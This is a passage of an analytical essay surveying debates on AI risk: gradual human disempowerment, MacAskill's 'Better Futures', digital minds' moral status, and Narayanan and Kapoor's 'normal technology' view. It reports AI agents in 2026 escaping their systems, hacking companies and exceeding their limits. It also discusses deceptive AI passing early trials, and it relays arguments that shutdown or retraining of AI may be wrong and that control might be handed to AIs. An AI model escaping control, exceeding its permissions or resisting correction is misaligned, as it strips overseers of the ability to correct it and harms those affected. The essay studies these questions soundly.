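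Shareholders and voters could also step in, since they have the legal power to do so now and AI would have to erode it over years in full view. Kulveit and colleagues reply that using one institution to restrain another only shifts the burden. If voters rely on the state to correct the economy, much more depends on the state staying responsive to them, and the state is under the same pressure. Ownership might not help much either. Christiano imagines AI advisers convincing investors that their money is having an effect when it isn't. These replies show that several safeguards could fail together, but not that all of them would fail before people noticed and acted.

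In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the broader criticism that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. As a result, he argues, society in their accounts slides towards disaster with little resistance. History suggests that people would resist more than this. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. AI now threatens the jobs of many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Countries would also respond differently, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies.

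Jedlička thinks the upheaval from transformative AI could come before the technology itself. He calls this a "social singularity", in which people act on their expectations of the technology and so change or prevent what they expected.

His criticism makes a smooth, worldwide decline much less believable, but it does less to show that people would succeed in resisting one. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it opposes and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain an uprising. Christiano also allowed for popular anger, but he expected it to be poorly directed and thought that states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Differences between countries therefore help only if a cautious country can stay cautious without falling too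 far behind.

### Two measurements

The best direct evidence so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent AI-written romantic messages word for word and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

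Two of the study's findings fit the theory of gradual disempowerment. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. Companies that train models to please users may therefore encourage dependence that users later regret.

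The patterns Sharma and colleagues found are still a long way from humanity losing control. Their study covered single conversations on one company's consumer service, and mostly measured the potential for harm because they couldn't see what people did afterwards. A person who lets a chatbot write their love letters can still have a job, vote and pay taxes that their government needs. The proposed link to losing control is that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even when the AI has distorted the team's values, but the study did not test this.

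Labour's share of income is closer to the economic mechanism, and Kulveit and colleagues would predict a lasting fall from the historical 60%. But the US share began to fall around 2000, long before companies used language models, and economists have also blamed foreign competition and the market power of large companies. Estimates vary with how statisticians count the self-employed. A further fall in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that AI was displacing people. A steady share would not be very reassuring either, because wages might hold up while some essential tasks still needed humans, then drop quickly once none did.

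### Keeping people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure human influence directly, such as by tracking how much of the economy and of public decision-making still depends on people. This is hard because a judge who uses AI to find precedents and a judge who signs whatever the AI has written both count as human decision-makers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might notice the decline only after they have given up their authority, and calls for a formal definition and for long-term studies that could detect it earlier. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation permanently disempowers people only if they can no longer reverse it. A public agency could therefore also test itself by running for a week without its AI.

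A second group of measures would reserve certain decisions for humans, such as criminal sentencing, the use of force and lawmaking. These rules protect people only if the person deciding has enough time and knowledge to disagree with the AI. They also make decisions slower and more expensive, so a country might abandon them if its competitors had no such rules. That is a reason to seek international agreement before these disadvantages become very large.

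Taxing AI profits would keep people fed, but as the rentier-state example shows, it could leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Spreading ownership of the AI economy would give them a stronger position, because their income from it would not require a new political decision every year. The shares would have to carry real voting power, and the owners would need advice they could trust. Ownership can supplement political rights but not replace them, because a government could still confiscate the shares.

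On this view, research on aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent the loss of human influence. A perfectly aligned system would help a company replace its workers if the company wanted to, and aligning the system would not remove the competitive pressure behind that decision. Such research is still useful, since misaligned systems would make the loss of influence faster and harder to reverse.

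A short pause in training new models would have a similar limitation. Companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already had, and they would face the same incentives when the pause ended. A pause would help if governments used it to set up measurements, protect human roles and distribute ownership. Even a lasting ban on superintelligence might not prevent gradual disempowerment, because the process requires only AI that is cheaper than people at most of the work that gives them influence.

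## Survival with most of the future's value lost

A society could avoid takeovers, coups and collapse and still lose most of the value its future could have had. It might, for example, treat trillions of conscious machines as property, or let the first company to reach other star systems keep them forever. Such futures fall under what Bostrom calls flawed realization. They are the main subject of MacAskill's *Better Futures*, an essay series that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025.

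### Why MacAskill thinks survival is the smaller problem

The essays split the expected value of the future into two factors: the chance that humanity survives, and the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best future it could achieve. Extinction counts as zero. Suppose survival is 80% likely and the average surviving future is worth 10% of the best one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Eliminating extinction risk would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the same extinction risk, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

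The ratio depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is the top of MacAskill's own range. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, he once put the figure below 1%, raised it to nearly 10% after hearing arguments that future people might steer towards the best outcomes, and then settled on 5% to 10%.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from ending extinction risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
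|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.76 | 76 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

The two problems are equally large when the two percentages are equal. Someone who expects survivors to do very well by default should therefore worry more about extinction. The last row is close to MIRI's forecast for a world without aggressive government action. Even in that case, extinction is no larger a problem than a poor future if MacAskill is right about the value of surviving.

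The ratio compares complete solutions, which nobody can offer. The gap is narrower for small improvements, because one more percentage point of survival adds 0.001 and one more point of value adds 0.008. Work on survival would still do more good if a point of survival were more than eight times easier to gain, which is possible because people already know some ways to prevent pandemics and wars. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists ways to improve the surviving future but warns that many of them may prove misguided or even harmful.

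A future worth 10% of the best one could still be wonderful to live in. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that even a world with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could be far better than today's, and that its joy would be real. The missing 90% is a loss mainly on an impersonal view, because much of it consists of good lives that nobody ever lives. On a person-affecting view, survival matters much more than these percentages suggest.

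### A narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse think only a small range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of how well society handles many separate issues, such as how to treat digital minds, how many people to create and how to use the resources of space. A society that scored 80% on each of ten issues would get 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, of the best possible value. If it scored zero on any one issue, the future would have no value.

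*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that MacAskill understates the implications of a model in which the factors multiply. With hundreds of factors, an average future might have only about 10<sup>-20</sup> of the value of a near-best one, and work on survival would hardly matter compared with work on improving the future. But that result is a reason to doubt the model. If the issues add up instead of multiplying, a society that scores 80% on each of ten issues gets 80% of the value. The scores may also be linked, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other moral questions well too.

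How many possible futures would achieve most of the value also depends on ethics. On some views, value has an upper limit, and a free and happy civilisation in one galaxy might come close to it. On other views, value grows in proportion to the resources people devote to it, so a civilisation that used most galaxies for something else would lose nearly all the possible value.

### Whether reflection, wealth or trade would lead there anyway

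Even if very few possible futures achieve most of the value available, reaching one may not be hard if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, future people could try to find the best future, with superintelligent advisers to correct their factual mistakes and think through moral questions for the equivalent of millions of years.

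MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would lead people to agree. People today agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for, and their answers may diverge, just as two people who walk from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them or prefer not to learn them. If there are none, people have little reason to reach the same answer. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences was best.

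That last example also assumes that value falls steeply as soon as people miss the exact target, which is what the argument is meant to establish. If each utilitarian thought the other's favourite experience was 90% as good as their own, their disagreement would lose very little value.

Their doubts about moral progress are more persuasive. Many past gains, such as civil rights, came about because the people being wronged protested and organised. Chickens cannot do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Companies could also design digital minds that never complain.

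Greater wealth might make people more altruistic. People have only so much use for things like extra houses but can always find someone else to help, so even those with a weak wish to do good could eventually spend most of a vast fortune on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some selfish wishes have no limit either, since a person might collect galaxies or want ever more copies of themselves. They also note that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because many rich people plan to give their money away when they die, and none is rich on the scale the argument concerns.

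They see trade as the most likely route to a near-best future. Suppose most people want a pleasant human society in the Milky Way, and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The minority could take the distant galaxies and leave the Milky Way to everyone else, and both would get almost everything they wanted. Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose. It also requires people with good values to have some bargaining power, which is less likely if a small group seizes control.

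### Futures worse than extinction

Bargaining could also make the future much worse. Someone who knew that a rival cared about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless the rival gave up some of its resources. If the rival refused and the person carried out the threat, the suffering could far exceed all the suffering that has ever occurred on Earth. Risks of suffering on that scale are called s-risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that little public writing exists on such threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely.

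Vast suffering could also come from indifference. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides an animal's behaviour. A superintelligence that needed billions of worker systems might find that something like pain was the most efficient way to guide them, and it would have no reason to avoid this if it cared only about the work. The risk is greater if very simple programs can suffer than if suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-awareness.

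Some people rank these futures below extinction because extinction has a value of zero, while a future dominated by suffering has a negative value. In the earlier example, if surviving carried a 1% chance of a future ten times as bad as the best one is good, that chance would subtract 10% of the best future's value from the expected value of surviving, cancelling all of the original 10%. If the average surviving future were worse than extinction, raising the chance of survival would lower the expected value of the future.

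How bad such a future would be depends partly on how a person weighs suffering against happiness. Some give suffering more weight. Others think the good a civilisation can add is limited but the badness of suffering is not, so in a large enough universe even a small share of suffering would outweigh everything else. Someone who weighs the two equally, and thinks few future people would want to cause suffering, can take s-risks seriously and still regard survival as clearly good. All of them can agree on preventing the worst threats, even if that means giving up some progress on other goals.

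### The moral status of digital minds

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Nobody has a reliable test for whether AI systems have moral status, but the answer could affect most minds that will ever exist. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital beings could copy themselves quickly, use less energy and travel between stars much more easily than people can.

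Society could treat conscious AI systems as tools. MacAskill thinks this is the more likely mistake, and he doubts that AI systems could correct it by asking for rights, because companies that profit from owning them would have reason to train them not to ask. Society could also make the opposite mistake and, out of sympathy, give power to systems that have no inner life or have bad goals. If digital minds had full voting rights, they could soon hold almost all the votes because there would be so many of them.

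Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely challenging to keep those systems from threatening humanity without mistreating them. Constant surveillance, retraining and shutdown are sensible precautions with a dangerous machine, but most people would consider them serious wrongs if done to a person. Their conclusion does not depend on whether today's models are conscious, and it gives companies a reason not to create such systems before they know how to treat them.

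### Would a future run by AI be worthless?

Counting extinction as zero ignores any civilisation a misaligned AI might build afterwards. In 2018 Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors, meaning AIs he would rather hand the universe to than accept a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. This standard is demanding because the successor's future would have to be worth at least 90% as much as the future with aligned AI.

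Christiano warned against confusing whether an AI can suffer with whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. He thought it as accurate to compare AI systems with companies as with humanity's children, who people sometimes think will make their own strange art in space. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise something like profit. Even if such a system were conscious and deserved kind treatment, its plans for the universe could be worthless.

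He nevertheless thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His example was a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation under conditions much like Earth's. Its members would not share every human goal, but it is hard to say why their flourishing should count for much less than ours. He guessed that good successors could recover about 25% of the value lost by building unaligned AI, though he thought further study could move that figure to zero or above 90%. If the 25% figure is right and all the extinction risk in the earlier example comes from AI, preventing that risk would add 0.015 instead of 0.02.

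Others are more hopeful. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often dismiss these futures because they picture a paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything into paperclips, or assume that an AI's preferences would be roughly random. Training on human writing could make an AI's preferences less random. An essay in Forethought's newsletter goes further and defends handing control to AIs that pursue the good. It argues that these AIs would only have to do better than humans, whose future will probably fall far short of the best possible and whose values will change greatly anyway. Under one possible deal, present human values would govern the space around Earth and the AIs would govern distant regions.

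The argument that the target is narrow supports that comparison, but it also implies that a valuable AI future is less likely. If thoughtful humans would probably miss the target, an AI with goals that nobody chose would probably miss it too. A handoff therefore looks attractive mainly for systems that developers have deliberately and successfully trained to seek what is good. Training them that way requires much of the same alignment research that would have failed if a system were misaligned.

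Who holds power is a separate question from how much value the future contains. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it means for AI to gain power and for humans to lose it, and what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. The distinction matters because an AI might take the resources beyond the solar system and leave people to govern themselves on Earth. If it took away their self-government too, people could object even if it used those resources to create vast amounts of joy, just as a nation can object to being conquered by a wise and generous empire. Someone who judges futures only by their total value would not count this objection, while someone who cares about self-government might consider it decisive.

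Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, rejects the idea that humanity loses everything if alignment fails, and wants people to keep their promises to AI models and avoid treating them in ways that would be agony for a person. A commenter asked when in training the mistreatment begins, since a model produces random text at first and acquires a stable character only later. Seru's advice about keeping promises is easy to follow. Coexistence would still depend on the models wanting people to do well, and treating them kindly does not guarantee that.

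Christiano preferred to build aligned AI even if an unaligned successor would probably be good, because aligned AI would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice. He regarded good successors as a backup plan.

### Keeping options open

MacAskill's policy proposals reflect the same preference for delay. In his essay, he proposes sunset clauses for major new laws and institutions. Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on permanent terms started after five years, and the terms took effect four years later. A law on AI could expire after a set amount of computing instead of a number of years, since a great deal might happen in a few months.

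Temporary rules may work badly for the rights of digital minds. If a law gave them the vote, they could soon form the majority that decided whether to renew it. If a law made them property, their owners would gain a strong interest in renewing it. MacAskill therefore wants public debate about their economic and political rights as well as their welfare, and wants AI companies to follow Anthropic in hiring staff to work on AI welfare. He also thinks companies should try to give AI systems good values as well as make them controllable. Good values would improve the advice these systems gave people, and might make the future less bad if the systems took over.

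Space raises a similar problem, because whoever gets there first may keep what they find. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured a small part of it could outgrow every rival without fighting a war. MacAskill suggests new laws or treaties that require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to its resources. Limits on using resources closer to Earth could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such rules now because they expect large-scale settlement to be decades away, but that also means they have little interest in negotiating them.

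None of this helps much if important decisions come faster than people can think about them. MacAskill would like to slow the intelligence explosion, for instance by keeping humans involved in AI research and having the United States and China limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. He would also like donors to fund AI work on moral and strategic questions as soon as the systems are good enough.

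## The case against putting extinction first

Treaties about other star systems seem an odd priority to anyone who expects AI to matter mainly through its effects on jobs, policing and hospitals over the next few decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for that expectation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

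### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think people who fear superintelligence should focus on power rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than those people.

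Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But a capable system can cause a catastrophe only if it also gains a great deal of power. MIRI doubts that anyone could prevent that, so its argument depends heavily on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead use ordinary engineering methods to limit the system's power, and would rely much less on alignment. Developers would give a system only the access its task requires, circuit breakers would stop it when it crosses a safety limit, operators would be able to reverse its actions, and auditors would check it before and after release.

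Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess, where a human partner can hardly improve on a computer's choices. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

If AI research or hacking turns out to resemble chess, a human supervisor will either slow the system down or approve whatever it proposes. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that requiring a person to approve every decision leads to rubber-stamping or to defeat by a less careful competitor. They expect market forces to keep people in control by other means, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about AI that makes so few errors that companies have good commercial reasons to trust it with more.

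### Decades to adapt

A new AI method affects society only after companies have built products with it and people have changed how they work. Electricity did little to raise productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

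Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to recognise cases that doctors had spotted.

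Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption would also expose misaligned systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well in early trials, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help catch deception.

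They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project objects to categorizing risks this way and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports the objection, because astronomers took a 2% chance seriously. They could also settle the question years before any impact, whereas if MIRI is right about deceptive systems, the question about AI might not be settled until a takeover happens.

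The AI Futures Project also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Factory owners needed decades to work out how to use electric motors, but a superintelligence might design a new factory in an afternoon. It would still need money, materials and people's permission, so adoption could be much faster than in the past but not instant.

### The record since 2025

Narayanan later said, in a July 2026 conference talk titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. MIRI expects that kind of discontinuity. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried about it, partly because he thinks no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

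In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will study both AI progress and the obstacles to its use (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. To see how close AI is to improving itself, they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the test with better models.

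That result is less reassuring than it seems, because AI might speed up AI research a great deal before it could write a paper that experts would accept. As Kapoor and colleagues note, AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify. Much of AI research involves such tasks, since researchers can measure whether a change makes training cheaper or a program faster.

Labour market evidence also supports the framework. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI is too dangerous to treat as normal, but he agreed in 2026 that its effects on jobs were still modest. Unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel likewise describes people adopting generative AI in an ordinary way. But the years before a sudden change would probably look ordinary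 too, so this evidence can't show whether one is coming.

Events have counted more heavily against the claim that risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. In the episodes Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe, AI agents got out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies without any industry having to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their reply to Thompson that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. A misaligned system would not have to either. For both threats, Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening the likely targets, which would have helped the companies that were hacked.

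Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis. That is a large omission, both because a government that fears losing a war may not take decades to adopt a new weapon and because armies are central to the fear of AI-enabled coups.

### When precaution does the damage

Narayanan and Kapoor direct most of their policy criticism at non-proliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build models or banning the release of their weights. If only a few companies can build the best models, those companies gain market power and only their staff can study the models closely. A flaw in one model also becomes a flaw in every product that relies on it, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines that ran Windows. And a society that depends on keeping AI scarce will be badly prepared if someone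 steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's reply to Thompson, lists three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens companies instead of those who misuse their products, or it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. The more of these signs are present, the stronger the justification has to be.

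Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption as a historical warning against restricting access to AI. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that it would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later decisions by the executive branch undid the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. Nuclear non-proliferation has held up better, with great effort, because bombs require enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar bottleneck for AI, and say that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best. The largest training runs do have a bottleneck, since they need advanced chips that only a few companies can make, but the claim becomes more accurate as training gets cheaper.

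They also object to basing restrictions on anyone's P(doom). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle also supports restrictions, since reasonable people can refuse to let companies expose them to a danger that the companies' own leaders acknowledge.

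### Harms people already live with

Other critics object less to the forecasts than to the priorities. Richards and colleagues want governments to concentrate on mass surveillance, manipulation, military misuse and the effects on workers. Researchers have documented many of these harms and proposed remedies, whereas plans for a distant superintelligence rest on guesses that become less reliable the further ahead people try to predict. A simple military AI with control over nuclear weapons could kill millions, and Richards and colleagues think a flawed, less intelligent system is more likely to cause such a disaster than a superintelligent one.

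Narayanan and Kapoor add discrimination, inequality and the decline of the free press. They compare these to the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution, which also came from people using new technology for their own ends. They share Kasirzadeh's interest in accumulating harms but think such harms are unlikely to become existential. Some critics, including Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, find even this view too accepting. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she rejects the label "normal". Calling AI normal may calm fears about superintelligence, but it can also make job losses or surveillance sound like something people have to put up with.

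Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Society does not reason this way about asteroid strikes, and spends little on preventing them. The comparison is fair if the probability of extinction is tiny, but many people who fear extinction do not think it is tiny. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knows how to estimate it.

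Richards and colleagues think the probability is very low, for a reason close to Kaveh's. They argue that AI depends on people for its power stations, chips and data centres, and that automating all of that would be slow enough to give people many chances to intervene. But they don't show that people would take those chances, and each further step towards automation would probably be profitable.

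Some critics distrust the warnings because of who gives them. An essay in Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that talking about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies less than repairing the harm they do now. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all backed a slowdown in September 2026, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later called the November proposals from Anthropic's Dario Amodei "regulatory capture". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) answers that the company heads may be trying to fool everyone while AI really is deadly. Doubts about their motives are a good reason to ask people who have no product to sell. One such group, MIRI, wants the companies stopped and is at least as worried as the company heads are.

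In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. The idea's origin may explain why it appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but an idea from fiction can still turn out to be right.

### Whose idea of a good future?

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp welcome the study of human extinction but object to the values behind much of it. They describe a "Techno-Utopian Approach" that combines transhumanism, the belief that there is value in moving beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, the belief that there should be as much well-being in the universe as possible; and strong longtermism, the belief that effects on the far future can outweigh the needs of people alive today. Together these beliefs support Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation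 would be an existential catastrophe even if society were fair and sustainable.

Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet existential-risk researchers have influenced the United Nations and the British government. Their work is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires fund much of it. Cremer and Kemp consider it very risky to give a small minority so much say over humanity's fate. That minority might recommend measures that do more harm than good, a danger Cremer and Kemp call "response risk". They want to separate research on how catastrophes happen from judgements about which futures are best, and to give the public a part in deciding which risks are worth taking.

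Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular moral view can still be correct. Their criticism matters most for Bostrom's fear of stagnation and MacAskill's fear of a mediocre future, because both depend on contested ideas about what the future should contain. It matters much less for MIRI's fear, since people don't have to be transhumanists or utilitarians to object to the death of everyone alive. More democracy might also lead to stricter limits on AI. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition in place until there was the kind of public consent that Cremer and Kemp want.

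### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many of these critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online survey experiments with about 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. They then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

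Under the hypothesis, people who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about present harms. They became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate problems than existential ones. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate should not treat the two as alternatives.

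A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim is untrue. The experiments are strong evidence against it as a claim about public concern, at least in the short term. But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from hearing months of warnings from the heads of AI companies. The experiments also did not measure what legislators, journalists or funders do. Richards and colleagues worry mainly about these institutions, because a parliament passes a limited number of laws each year and researchers have limited time. A committee that spends months on extinction may have no time left for facial recognition, even if voters can worry about both.

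To test that, researchers would have to compare bills, hearings and research budgets before and after a surge of warnings, such as the one in September 2026. They might find that the warnings helped. A politician who starts reading about AI because of extinction may go on to support rules about deepfakes, and a law that requires companies to report serious incidents would help with both kinds of danger. The two concerns are more likely to compete over rules that serve only one of them. Richards and colleagues give the example of limiting the open release of models, which might help contain a dangerous system but make it harder to promote transparency and prevent monopolies.

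### Ordinary regulation and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want each industry's regulators to supervise how AI is used in that industry. Their best example is self-driving cars, where officials set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Their example of regulation failing is social media. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone, so companies had little reason to change and regulators were slow to act.

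Liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, has the same weakness when the cause is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to trying to identify every risk in advance, but they worry that it could discourage useful development. A legal scholar reviewing their work in Jotwell points out that their case against drastic measures does not extend to laws on existing harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and job losses. Their view therefore gives little support to companies that oppose all regulation.

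For catastrophic risks they rely on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They sort the measures into four groups.

| Aim | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks; transparency rules; technical experts in government | Still useful |
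| Prepare specific defences | Early warning systems; incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spread access and authority | Open release of models; competition; several regulators instead of one | Could make the AI harder to control |

MIRI could support most of this list, although it would expect nothing on it to stop a superintelligence. The two views conflict over the last group, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing cautiously. In cybersecurity, they would pay experts to look for weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, which have far fewer defenders than technology companies. They accept that restricting access to the most capable models might help in the short run, so a brief delay before release is compatible with their approach if defenders use the time.

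The programme for workers goes beyond compensating them for lost jobs. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Narayanan and the economist Gabriel Unger argue that too much AI research aims to replace people and too little aims to help them do more. They attribute this to economic incentives and the culture of computer science rather than to the technology itself. Redirecting research would also slow gradual disempowerment, because companies would still need their staff.

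All this requires many parts of government to work well together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not known for that. Better defences for thousands of hospitals need legislation, money and years of follow-up, whereas a ban on releasing a model needs one decision. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that policymakers who neglect this work will take harsher and less effective measures later. They also advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Governments could change course more quickly if they agreed in advance what evidence would persuade them, and the repeated tests of whether AI can do open-ended research could supply some of that evidence.

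## How likely each outcome is

The best-known surveys include many probability estimates for extinction or mass death caused by AI, but few for power concentration, a future in which humanity survives but little of value exists, or a world that never builds superintelligence. The behaviour of AI agents, which repeatedly went beyond their limits in 2026, also provides evidence, but mainly about misalignment.

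### Surveys and forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace, Julia Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. In October 2023, most of them answered one of three versions of a question about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) recruited a panel of 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026.

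| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
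| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
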